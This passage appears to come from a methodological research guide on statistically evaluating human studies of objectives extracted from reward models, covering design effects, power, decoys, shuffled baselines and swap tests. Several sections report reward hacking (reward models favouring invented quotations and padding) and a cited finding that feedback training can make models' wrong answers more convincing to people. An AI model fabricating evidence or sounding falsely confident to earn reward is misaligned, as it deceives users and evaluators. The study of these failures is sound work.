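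Repeating the extraction captures only part of the variation. If every run analyses the same checkpoints, the results can't show whether a policy retrained from a different random seed would develop the same habits. Retraining is expensive, but a researcher making a claim about the reward model rather than one policy should do it at least once.

### Don't test only the best objectives

A study of medical search shows how the choice of items can make a result look better than it is. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained sparse autoencoders on the numerical representations that a search system uses to match medical questions with documents. A language model described each feature the autoencoders learned, based on texts that activated it. The same model then read each description and predicted whether the feature would be active on other texts.

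Five medical experts tried the same prediction task, answering on a four-point scale from "Definitely not" to "Definitely yes". Their averaged answers were right for 27 of 30 passages and correlated with the truth at 0.81. All three errors were false negatives.

Bouchacourt and Brison drew the features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores. The autoencoder in their main test had 3,072 features, and the average correlation between the language model's predictions and the true values was about 0.44 on documents like those used in training. The experts therefore saw features whose descriptions a language model could already apply accurately. Their 90% accuracy is good evidence that doctors can use the best descriptions, but a user can't judge from it how far to trust a typical one.

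The correlations of 0.81 and 0.44 don't show that experts beat the model either. The first is calculated from 30 answers, each averaged over five people. The second is an average of separate correlations for each feature, each based on at most six texts. With so few texts, some features will have reached the top 60 partly by luck. Thirty passages is a small test even of the top features, since the 95% interval for 27 correct out of 30 is about 74% to 97%. Bouchacourt and Brison describe the expert study as small.

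Obj-Disco makes a similar selection before any rater is involved, because it discards candidates that fail its automated interpretability check. A human study of the final lists covers only objectives that passed, so it can't show whether the check works. A researcher could test the check by mixing ten objectives that passed with ten that failed and asking raters to apply all 20. If raters apply the failed objectives just as consistently as the others, the check is not selecting for interpretability.

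Sampling from every score level gives a fairer overall figure. For example, if ten runs produce 40 different objectives, the researcher might test five from each of three score levels.

| Automated score | Objectives in the group | Raters' accuracy on the five tested |
|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 90% |
| Middle | 20 | 70% |
| Low | 12 | 50% |

Weighting each accuracy by the size of its group gives 68% for the whole set, compared with 90% for the high scorers alone. The breakdown also shows that the automated score is informative, which a study of only high scorers could not have shown.

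### Prompts and raters

The default should be a random sample of prompts that the extraction method never used. Random sampling works badly for objectives that rarely apply. If 2% of prompts ask about something illegal, a sample of 100 will contain two on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. For these objectives, the researcher can add a second sample of relevant prompts and report its results separately.

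*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, suggests saving effort by favouring examples on which the models differ. This is sensible as long as the researcher adjusts the results for this selection. Suppose that two policies give noticeably different answers to 30% of prompts, and that raters judge the new policy more permissive on 70% of those. Over all prompts, the new policy is more permissive on 21%, less permissive on 9% and no different on 70%. Reporting only the raters' 70% would exaggerate the change.

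The best way to divide the work among raters depends on whether the researcher wants to judge each objective or compare methods. Judging each objective requires many raters per objective. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* used a power calculation to set a minimum of 15 crowd workers per topic, for a 90% chance of a significant result, and describes earlier work with eight annotators as underpowered.

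*How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (Steen and Markert, 2021) recommends the opposite for comparing methods. Steen and Markert collected 1,500 scores, on a seven-point scale, for the coherence of summaries written by four automated systems and by people. For the same total number of judgements, giving each annotator different documents produced more reliable results than having several annotators judge the same ones, because every new document adds information about the systems.

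Annotators agreed poorly about individual summaries, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.22. But when Steen and Markert repeatedly split the data into halves that shared no annotators or documents, the average scores of the five sources had a correlation of 0.96 between halves. One very good or very bad system can easily raise a correlation over five points, so the figure may overstate the method's reliability somewhat. It still shows that annotators who disagree about single items can rank systems consistently.

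A researcher comparing two extraction methods should therefore spread raters over as many objectives and prompts as possible, and keep the small shared set recommended earlier for measuring agreement.

### Repeated judgements from the same rater

Ten judgements from one rater contain less information than one judgement from each of ten raters, because a careless or unusually perceptive rater affects all ten. The design effect measures the loss. *Observed intra-cluster correlation coefficients in a cluster survey sample of patient encounters* defines it as the variance of a result under the actual sampling plan divided by its variance under simple random sampling with the same number of observations. If every rater gives $m$ judgements, it is

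$$\text{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation within raters, which measures how much more alike two judgements by the same rater are than two judgements by different raters. When $\rho$ is high, extra judgements from the same people add little. This differs from the reliability in the previous section, which measures how alike different raters' scores for the same response are, and for which higher values are better.

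*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values of $\rho$ in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. For right-or-wrong answers with an average accuracy of 40%, a $\rho$ of 0.1 means that raters' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. Differences of that size are quite plausible among crowd workers.

Ignoring the problem can produce many false positives. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all systems were equally good, with 100 documents and three judgements per summary. When the same three annotators judged every summary, standard tests found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 annotators, the false positive rate was about 8%.

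### The identification study recomputed

In Obj-Disco's identification study, accuracy was 39.9% with selected examples and 25.5% with random ones. Chen and colleagues compared each accuracy with the 25% expected from guessing, but they report no direct test of the difference between them. The 14.4-point gap needs its own test, because one significant result and one non-significant result don't establish that two conditions differ.

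The calculations below are recomputations from the published figures, not results from the paper. If there were 200 independent judgements in each condition, the gap divided by its standard error would be

$$z = \frac{0.399 - 0.255}{\sqrt{0.327 \times 0.673 \times \left(\frac{1}{200}+\frac{1}{200}\right)}} \approx 3.1$$

The figure 0.327 is the average accuracy over both conditions. A $z$ above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level, so on this calculation the gap is clearly significant.

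But 20 workers gave the 400 judgements. Suppose each worker gave 20 and saw only one kind of example. With $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$. The standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.9}$, and $z$ falls to about 1.8.

| Comparison | Independent judgements | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected examples against random examples | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
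| Selected examples against the 25% chance rate | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.2 |

The finding that workers beat chance with selected examples is therefore fairly secure. The claim that selected examples work better than random ones is weaker, because under these assumptions the difference loses significance once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.08. The published margin of 6.5 points for the selected examples is slightly narrower than the 6.8 points that 200 independent judgements would give, so it evidently does not account for repeated judgements. With a design effect of 2.9, the margin would be about 12 points.

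This analysis assumes a particular allocation of work. Chen and colleagues say that they split the judgements evenly between the two kinds of example, but not whether each worker saw both. If each worker judged ten of each, their general skill would affect both accuracies and largely cancel out of the difference. With $\rho = 0.1$, $z$ would rise to about 3.2 if every worker benefited equally from selected examples, but it would be lower if some benefited much more than others. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that crossover designs like this have their own design effects, so the simple formula should not be applied to them.

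Uneven workloads make matters worse. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a study of stroke patients, uses a version of the formula by Kerry and Bland that allows for groups of different sizes:

$$\text{DE} = 1 + \rho\big((cv^2 + 1)\,m - 1\big)$$

Here $m$ is the average number of judgements per rater, and $cv$ is the standard deviation of the number of judgements per rater divided by $m$. If five workers in a condition gave 36 judgements each and five gave 4, the average would still be 20, but $cv$ would be 0.8. The design effect would be about 4.2 and $z$ about 1.5. A crowdwork study should therefore cap the number of questions each person can answer.

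### The matching study recomputed

The matching study's published percentages imply 171 choices for the Obj-Disco policy, 130 for Zero-Shot, 99 for the base model and 80 for Iter-Filter. The recomputation starts from these counts.

A test designed for two separate groups of people would be wrong here, because the options compete for the same choice. Each vote for the Obj-Disco policy is a vote that Zero-Shot could not get, so when one share rises by chance the other tends to fall. This makes the difference between them more variable than it would be for independent groups. A suitable test sets aside the votes for the other two options and asks whether the remaining 301 are evenly split:

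$$z = \frac{171-130}{\sqrt{171+130}} = \frac{41}{17.3} \approx 2.4$$

The two-sided p-value is 0.018. Chen and colleagues compared Obj-Disco with three alternatives and applied a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. Multiplying 0.018 by three gives about 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, but they report a corrected p-value below 0.010.

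The paper does not name its pairwise test, so the reason for the discrepancy is uncertain. A one-sided test that treats the two shares as coming from separate groups of 480 would give a corrected p of about 0.007, which fits the published figure, but other tests might too.

Obj-Disco's leads over the base model and Iter-Filter remain statistically significant after this recomputation, with $z$ values of 4.4 and 5.7, respectively. The threshold is about 2.4 after correcting for three comparisons. Repeated judgements by the same workers could still weaken this evidence. The table is based on the assumption that each of the 16 workers gave 30 judgements.

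| Obj-Disco's lead over | Independent judgements | $\rho = 0.05$ | $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Shot | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Base model | 4.4 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Iter-Filter | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.9 |

It is hard to say which column is closest to the truth. Workers didn't know which policy had written each response, so they couldn't favour one by name. But a worker who always matched on length would keep choosing whichever policy wrote answers of the right length, which would make $\rho$ greater than zero. The evidence is strong that Obj-Disco beats Iter-Filter, but only suggestive that it beats Zero-Shot.

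None of these calculations covers variation between extraction runs. The description of the study omits how many runs supplied the objectives for the policies. If each method's objective came from a single lucky or unlucky run, collecting more votes would only measure the effect of that luck more precisely.

### Decide how many judgements to collect

Power is the probability that a study will find a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent judgements needed in each condition is roughly

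$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the expected accuracies, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Distinguishing 40% accuracy from 25% takes $7.84 \times 0.4275 / 0.0225$, or about 150 judgements per condition. Halving the gap roughly quadruples that number, so distinguishing 32.5% from 25% takes about 570.

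The researcher then multiplies the required number by the design effect. If each rater gives ten judgements and $\rho$ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the requirement rises from 150 to about 285. The table shows the totals for other ways of dividing the work in a study with separate raters in each condition.

| Judgements per rater | Design effect | Judgements per condition | Raters per condition |
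|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 210 | 42 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 285 | 29 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 435 | 22 |
| 40 | 4.9 | 735 | 19 |

Going from 20 to 40 judgements per rater adds 300 judgements in total but reduces the number of raters needed by only three. With $\rho = 0.1$, this study needs more than 15 raters, however many judgements each one makes. Ten judgements each is a reasonable compromise, since every rater also has to read the instructions and practise.

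By the same arithmetic, 200 judgements at a design effect of 2.9 are equivalent to about 69 independent ones. A study of that size would have only about a 50% chance of detecting a real difference between 40% and 25%. An observed gap would have to reach about 15 points to be significant, so the study would also exaggerate any smaller effect it detected. If the true gap were 8 points, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by a factor of nearly two or more.

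Small human studies are common. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a 2021 survey by van der Lee and colleagues in which the median human evaluation used 100 generated texts, and only 23% of papers reported statistical significance analyses. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated the most common design at a large natural language processing conference, which used three workers and 100 items. That design had adequate power only for differences of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, given the variation in most of the paper's datasets.

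Simulation is also the best way to plan a study with several sources of variation. The researcher chooses an average difference and a plausible spread for raters and objectives, generates artificial answers and runs the planned analysis on them. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the share of significant results is the estimated power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* publishes estimates from six sets of human ratings that can be used as a starting point. If only general differences in strictness are counted, these estimates imply a $\rho$ between 0 and about 0.25. They come from rating tasks, so a pilot with the actual question is better. But a pilot with five raters will estimate $\rho$ badly, so it is safer to plan for a value at the high end.

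### Mixed-effects models

The design effect is a useful approximation for planning. For the final analysis, a mixed-effects model can account for differences between raters and between objectives at the same time. In the identification study, it could take this form:

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1-P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + (\beta_1 + a_i + b_j)\,C$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that rater $i$ correctly identifies objective $j$, and $C$ is 1 for selected examples and 0 for random ones. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps the predicted probability between 0 and 1.

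The fixed effects $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ describe the average rater and objective, and $\beta_1$ is the result of interest. If accuracy rose from 25% to 40%, the odds would double from 1 to 3 to 2 to 3, and $\beta_1$ would be $\log 2$, or 0.69.

The other terms are random effects. Some raters are more skilled than others ($u_i$), and some objectives are easier to recognise ($v_j$). The selected examples can also help some raters more than others ($a_i$), and help more with some objectives than with others ($b_j$). The model treats these raters and objectives as draws from larger populations and estimates how widely each effect varies. Steen and Markert recommend including both kinds of variation, since annotators can differ in which system they prefer as well as in how strict they are.

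An invented example shows why the variation between objectives matters. Ten objectives gain an average of 15 percentage points from selected examples. If each gains about 15 points, a new objective will probably gain about as much. But the same average could come from two objectives that go from 25% to 100% and eight that don't change. The standard error across objectives is then 10 points, so the average gain is only 1.5 standard errors from zero. With enough raters, the gain might still be highly significant in an analysis that ignored the variation between objectives, but it would poorly predict the gain for a new objective.

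This doesn't apply if the developer cares only about three particular objectives. Those three are then the whole population of interest, so the researcher should estimate a separate result for each one without treating them as a random sample.

Other tasks require some changes to the model. For ratings from 1 to 5, Steen and Markert's ordered model estimates the probability of giving each score or a lower one. For the scoring test, the researcher can model the human score from the judge's score, with a separate intercept and slope for each objective. This avoids the pooling problem described earlier. When the objectives come from several runs, the model should also include a random effect for the run, because objectives from the same list are not independent.

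Mixed-effects models are less dependable when there are few raters, objectives or runs, because no method can estimate variation well from three examples, and the software may fail to fit all the random effects. A simpler alternative is to average the data first. If 20 raters each judge both kinds of example, the researcher can calculate one difference per rater and run an ordinary t-test on the 20 differences. This accounts for repeated judgements by the same rater but not for variation between objectives. Repeating the test with one difference per objective helps, and a result that holds in both analyses is fairly safe.

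### What to preregister and report

Preregistration means publishing the plan, with a date, before collecting the data. It prevents a researcher from trying several analyses and reporting the one that worked, which is tempting when a study could count objectives, raters or runs in so many ways. The plan should state:

- the claim under test, the one comparison that will decide it, and whether the test is one-sided;
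- how many times the extraction method will run, and the rule for choosing objectives from the results;
- how the researcher will choose prompts and recruit raters, and how many judgements each rater will give in each condition;
- the smallest difference worth detecting, with the power calculation and the assumed $\rho$;
- the rules for excluding raters and for stopping data collection;
- the statistical model, the correction for multiple comparisons, and what to simplify if the model doesn't fit.

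Correcting for multiple comparisons matters most when a study tests each objective separately. With ten independent tests at the 5% level and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

The report should include a table with the numbers of correct and incorrect answers, as well as percentages. For example, the two conditions in the identification study can't both have had exactly 200 judgements, because no whole number of correct answers out of 200 gives 39.9%. The report should also list every extraction run, including any that failed, and say how many judgements each rater gave in each condition.

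Few studies have met this standard. Steen and Markert examined 95 human evaluations of summaries and found that only 26 described their design in full, while 58 didn't state the total number of annotators. Chen and colleagues do better than many because they give the number of workers and judgements for all three of their studies. If they had also reported how they allocated workers, the results for each objective and which pairwise test they used, most of the assumptions above would have been unnecessary.

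Anonymised raw data is more useful than any summary, because other researchers can fit their own models to it. If the researcher can't release the data, the report should at least give the estimated $\rho$ or the spread of the random effects. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* notes that trial reports often leave out the figures that others need for planning, and so do reports of human evaluations.

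Finally, the researcher should give a confidence interval for the main difference, especially when it isn't significant. Suppose raters are 5 points more accurate with one method's objectives than with another's, and the interval runs from −7 to 17 points. These data are compatible with a 15-point advantage, so they don't show that the methods are equally good. An interval from −2 to 3 points would justify saying that any difference is small.

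## Detect approval of wrong objectives and rejection of right ones

Even a large, carefully analysed study can give misleading results if raters approve of objectives that the reward model doesn't reward, or reject strange ones that it does. To find out how often raters make these mistakes, the researcher has to include some objectives that the model is already known to reward and some that it is known not to.

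A decoy objective is one the researcher knows is wrong but shows to raters as if a method had extracted it. Suppose raters see each objective with a few response trajectories and say whether it describes what the policy learned from the reward model. They approve 80% of the extracted objectives but also 60% of the decoys.

Let $t$ be the share of extracted objectives that are right, $a$ the approval rate for right objectives and $d$ the approval rate for wrong ones. The overall approval rate $x$ is then

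$$x = ta + (1-t)d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{x-d}{a-d}$$

The decoys estimate $d$ as 0.6, but nobody knows $a$.

| If raters approve this share of right objectives | This share of the extracted objectives is right |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 67% |
| 80% | 100% |

Half of the extracted objectives could therefore be wrong even when the approval rate is 80%. To narrow the range, the researcher needs an estimate of $a$, which can come from planted objectives (those deliberately built into a reward).

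### Explanations that persuade when they are wrong

An approval rate of 60% for wrong explanations is realistic. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested four methods for explaining how a model classifies images. GradCAM and BagNet colour the regions of a photo that count towards a prediction. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of the photo to parts of training images. In one task, Mechanical Turk workers saw a photo of a bird, the model's prediction and an explanation, and rated their confidence that the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so that workers had to rely on the explanations. Each study had 50 participants.

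| Explanation method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 points |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 points |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 points |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 points |

If the researchers had shown only correct predictions, GradCAM and ProtoPNet would have looked equally good. The results on wrong predictions show that GradCAM's explanations barely helped people tell correct predictions from wrong ones.

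Kim and colleagues attribute the high approval to confirmation bias. Some of it may instead reflect a general reluctance to disagree, which the study can't rule out because no group judged the predictions without explanations. With the names hidden, such a group would have had no basis for judging them. Decoys are useful in either case because they measure how often raters approve of wrong objectives.

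In a second task, workers saw four predictions with their explanations and chose the one they thought was correct. With GradCAM, they were right 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, about the chance rate. When the model was wrong, they could still identify its prediction 53.6% of the time. People evidently learned something from the explanations about what the model had chosen, but not whether the choice was correct. Showing several options side by side is therefore not enough to detect approval of wrong objectives if the most convincing option is always the right one.

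Workers' ratings of their own understanding didn't reveal the problem either. On a scale where 3 meant "fair" and 4 meant "good", the average was 3.8 after the task and fell only to 3.5 after workers saw their scores.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE asks for fine-grained ratings of vague criteria and hides the activation values that prototype methods use. Both objections are reasonable for the ProtoPNet and ProtoTree results, since people may judge a match differently if they know how strongly the model relied on it. These criticisms don't explain the GradCAM result, because GradCAM doesn't use prototypes.

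To make realistic decoys for a reward model, the researcher can take objectives extracted from a different reward model and use paired edits to confirm that they don't affect the first model's scores. The decoys should have the same length and style as the real objectives. The extraction method should also choose the decoys' example trajectories in the usual way, because a decoy with random examples would be too easy to reject. In the instructions, the researcher should tell raters that some objectives are wrong, but not how many.

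### Patterns that hold only in the examples shown

Raters can also describe the examples they see correctly but still misjudge the model. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in BERT, a language model from 2018. A common way to interpret a neuron is to collect the sentences that activate it most and look for something they share. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described people taking out or picking up objects. A rater who saw only one of these datasets would have given a confident but incomplete description of the neuron.

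To see how common this was, six annotators examined sets of ten sentences from four datasets, with two annotators per set. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of neurons), and the rest random sentences. Annotators didn't know whether a set contained top sentences or random ones.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
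|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Annotators found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so finding a pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a special meaning. The results for random sentences show that annotators weren't just imagining patterns everywhere. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

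Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to how BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to resemble each other. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the extreme sentences differ from one dataset to the next.

Some meanings do carry over from one dataset to another. For each neuron and each common word, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four. Although small, 1.9% is far above chance, so checking a second dataset can confirm that a pattern is real as well as show that it is an illusion.

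Annotators also differed greatly in how many patterns they saw, from 0.56 to 1.6 per set. Researchers should therefore compare each rater's approval of real objectives with their approval of decoys, since a generous rater will approve more of both.

Extracted objectives may depend on the dataset in the same way. When Chen and colleagues ran Obj-Disco with one reward model, DeBERTaV3, on four datasets, the lists of objectives were very different. On general dialogues, the objectives concerned factual accuracy and less speculation about sensitive topics. On summaries of Reddit posts, they concerned coherent narrative, concision and emotional context. Chen and colleagues reasonably present this as a way to choose a training dataset, but it also means that no single list describes what DeBERTaV3 rewards on every dataset.

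As a control, the researcher tests each objective on a second dataset. They collect the saved checkpoints' answers to new kinds of prompt, score them with the reward model, and ask raters whether the objective still fits. If "increase response detail" holds for advice but not for summaries, "increase detail when giving advice" would be a better description. But the policy might have failed to carry the habit over to summaries even though the reward model favours detail everywhere. Paired edits on the new prompts can show whether the reward for detail also differs between advice and summaries.

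Choosing examples that fit a trend can create a similar illusion within one dataset. Suppose a property's scores are pure noise over five checkpoints. About four in every 100 trajectories will still rise at every step, or would if two neighbouring scores were swapped, so 100 trajectories would typically supply enough examples for a question that shows four. Obj-Disco is less exposed to this than a method that looks for the steepest rises, because it chooses trajectories close to the average trend. But raters still can't tell from its examples how many other trajectories depart from that trend, so they should also see a random sample.

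### Compare with an untrained or shuffled baseline

An explanation can be accurate without describing anything a model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random parameters, which had learned little or nothing about language.

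A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to judge whether the words marked in some passages fitted each feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers replaced each word's representation with fresh random noise each time the word appeared, so the test could detect features with no consistent meaning.

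The descriptions of the random networks' features may well have been correct. Many of those features responded to just one or a few words, and even a random network can respond consistently to a word such as "river". In the trained networks, features became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are, in addition to how well someone can describe them.

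The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how people would have rated the features. Raters would probably have found single-word features very easy to understand. A high interpretability rating for such a feature would be accurate, but it would be weak evidence that training had produced the feature.

Random baselines are useful because they don't always match trained models, so their result isn't known in advance. Heap and colleagues found a wider gap between the two in the smaller Pythia models. They also cite earlier work in which the scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer networks, and a study of chess games in which trained networks gave much better features than random ones.

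More recent work on images has made the baseline part of the score. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) measure how well an autoencoder's features match concepts that people have labelled, such as a striped belly on a bird, and then subtract the score of an untrained autoencoder. They do this because a larger autoencoder has more features and so will match more concepts by luck. They also test whether the matched features respond when one attribute of an image changes. In their checks, only their own two measures reliably separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones. Other researchers still need to test the measures, but the result suggests the problem extends beyond language models.

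A shuffled reward can serve as the baseline for extracted objectives. This is particularly useful for Obj-Disco because neither of its automated checks, for interpretability and for a predictable trend, uses the reward. A phrase that accurately described a change unrelated to the reward could pass both, and only the step that selects candidates by their fit to the reward could exclude it.

To run the baseline, the researcher subtracts each prompt's average reward, then shuffles the remaining values among the answers to that prompt. This breaks the link between an answer's content and its reward. The researcher then runs Obj-Disco on the shuffled rewards and mixes the resulting objectives with the real ones for raters to judge.

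If raters approve 80% of the real objectives and 75% of the shuffled ones, their approval depends little on the reward. They may still be correct that the answers changed as described, since the shuffling doesn't affect the answers. In that case, the study would support a claim about the policy's behaviour but not about the reward model.

The researcher can use the same shuffles to check an objective's weight. The researcher prepares the real rewards in the same way, then fits the same list of objectives to them and to 19 shuffled versions. If the objective has no connection with the reward, its weight from the real rewards has a one-in-20 chance of being the largest of the 20 weights.

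### Generic objectives and the swap test

Some objectives would fit almost any trained chatbot. Detail or specificity is probably one of them. It appeared in all four Obj-Disco lists compared in the previous section, in the four published lists from the version that used only the first and last checkpoints, and in a list from the policy that Chen and colleagues retrained to remove a harmful objective.

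One possible reason is the prompt. Obj-Disco gives its proposer model three example objectives, one of which is "Increase specificity of details in response". The other two are about minimising harmful content and improving clarity and coherence. The proposer may repeat these examples in other words. Chen and colleagues don't report a run without them, so their effect is unclear. An easy test would be to remove the examples or replace them with unusual ones such as "use more questions".

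The objective may also be true. Many reward models favour longer answers, which usually contain more detail, so raters could be right to approve "increase response detail" for all of these models. But an objective that fits two reward models doesn't help a developer choose between them.

A swap test measures whether objectives are specific to a reward model. Chen and colleagues provide suitable material because they trained the same language model on the same dialogues with three different reward models. These are some of the objectives Obj-Disco extracted, with their weights.

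| Reward model | Extracted objectives |
|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | "increase factual accuracy and correctness of information" (0.66); "reduce explicit and inappropriate content generation" (0.48); "increase use of varied and domain-specific vocabulary" (0.34) |
| Skywork, 3 billion parameters | "enhance coherence and logical structure in explanations" (1.20); "incorporate empathetic validation and normalization of feelings" (0.44); "avoid engaging with or clarifying harmful or sensitive queries" (0.37) |
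| Skywork, 1 billion parameters | more cautious and ambiguous answers on controversial subjects (0.37); more disclaimers about safety and ethics (0.29) |

In the test, a rater compares one policy's answers to several new prompts from before and after training, then chooses which of the three lists describes the change. Random guessing would be correct 33% of the time. The prompts should include emotional problems, controversial questions and unethical requests, where the lists imply different behaviour. Here is an invented set of results.

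| Policy trained on | Chose the DeBERTaV3 list | Chose the larger Skywork model's list | Chose the smaller Skywork model's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTaV3 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Larger Skywork model | 15% | 45% | 40% |
| Smaller Skywork model | 15% | 42% | 43% |

Overall accuracy is 49%, well above chance. But raters who chose one of the Skywork lists for a Skywork policy picked the right one only about half the time. Raters could use the lists to tell DeBERTaV3 from the Skywork models but not to tell the Skywork models from each other, which isn't visible in the overall figure.

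The researcher can also swap single objectives between policies. Raters judge each objective once with the policy it came from and once with each of the other policies, without knowing which policy it came from. Again, the numbers are invented.

| Objective | Approval for its own policy | Average approval for the other policies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Increase response detail" | 85% | 82% | 3 points |
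| "Avoid engaging with or clarifying harmful or sensitive queries" | 60% | 20% | 40 points |

The swap shows that the objective about harmful queries is much more informative than the one about detail, even though fewer raters approved of it. Ranking the objectives by approval would therefore put the wrong one first.

These versions of the test compare policies, so they can't show what the reward models prefer. To test that, the researcher can collect pairs of responses that two reward models rank differently. One group of raters reads the first model's list, another group reads the second's, and both predict which response in each pair scores higher. If the lists are specific, the two groups should make different predictions, and each group's predictions should match its own model more often than the other. If the groups make the same predictions, they are probably relying on their general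 sense of a good answer.

A harder test would use more similar models. Fein and colleagues measured biases in three Skywork reward models that share a training procedure but started from different language models. If raters can match each objective to its model, the descriptions capture fine distinctions. If they can't, the result would be harder to interpret, because the models might reward the same things.

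For the same reason, a developer shouldn't discard an objective just because it fails a swap test. Three reward models might all reward flattery, and a developer would want to know that about each one. The swap test shows only whether an objective is distinctive, so developers need decoys and reward-side tests to check whether it is true.

### True objectives that sound wrong

Raters may also reject correct objectives because they seem absurd. The Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues studied often gave higher scores to text with extra spaces between words, though nobody would design a reward model to do this. A rater who saw "increase the number of spaces between words" on a list would probably assume the extraction method had made a mistake.

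Wang and colleagues also found that the model often favoured hallucinated content, such as unsupported quotes and made-up details. To a rater who didn't check the quotes, these answers would seem better supported. The rater might reject the objective "include invented quotations" but approve "provide more supporting evidence", a flattering description of the same answers. A developer who relied on this approval would keep an objective that encourages fabrication.

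Paired edits can show whether a reward model rewards only real quotations or any quotation. The researcher writes one answer with a real quotation, one with an invented quotation that is equally long and relevant, and one with no quotation. If the reward model scores the first two equally and above the third, it rewards quotations whether or not they are real. People need to check that the real quotation is genuine and the invented one is not, but they don't need to judge the objective.

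Raters can easily accept other odd objectives for the wrong reason. He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs of responses scored by a reward model based on Mistral-7B and identified six possible ways to exploit it, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Many raters would welcome numerical uncertainty, because "a 70% chance" is more useful than "probably" if the number has a basis. But it is a weakness if the reward model scores a number the policy invented just as highly. He and colleagues used the six patterns to create new training data, and the retrained reward models did better on two tests of reward hacking and judging bias. This is some evidence that the patterns were real weaknesses, although it doesn't confirm each one separately.

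A researcher can vary truth and plausibility independently to find out which one raters respond to. The study would include objectives of all four kinds in the table. The researcher would use reward-side tests to decide which objectives are true, and would ask a separate group to rate plausibility without seeing any examples. The approval rates in the table are invented.

| | True | False | Average |
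|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Implausible | 30% | 5% | 17.5% |
| Average | 60% | 37.5% | |

Approval is 22.5 percentage points higher on average for true objectives than for false ones, and 62.5 points higher for plausible objectives than for implausible ones. These raters notice the evidence, but their expectations affect approval far more. If the study had included only plausible true objectives and implausible false ones, approval would have been 90% and 5%, and the raters would have appeared highly accurate.

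Using raters like these to filter a list of objectives would remove 70% of the true but implausible ones, which are the ones a developer is least likely to think of alone. It's better to use a low plausibility rating to mark an objective as surprising and send it for a reward-side test.

### Confident wording and convincing errors

Raters can also misjudge the responses, even when they read the objective correctly. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking et al., 2023) reports that confident wording affected how people judged a language model's answers, including how many factual errors they noticed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that training on human feedback can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

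Both findings concern older models, but they still apply to how raters read response trajectories. The later answers come from a policy that has been trained to earn a high reward. If it has learned to sound confident, raters may think accuracy improved when it didn't. They would then approve an objective such as "increase factual accuracy and correctness of information", which has the largest weight on the DeBERTaV3 list above.

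Later evidence suggests that some surface features sway people less than they sway reward models. Bharadwaj and colleagues (2025) had people compare paired versions of answers side by side. Reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For added jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The experiment didn't test confident wording, and comparing two versions of one answer is easier than judging a single fluent answer about an unfamiliar subject.

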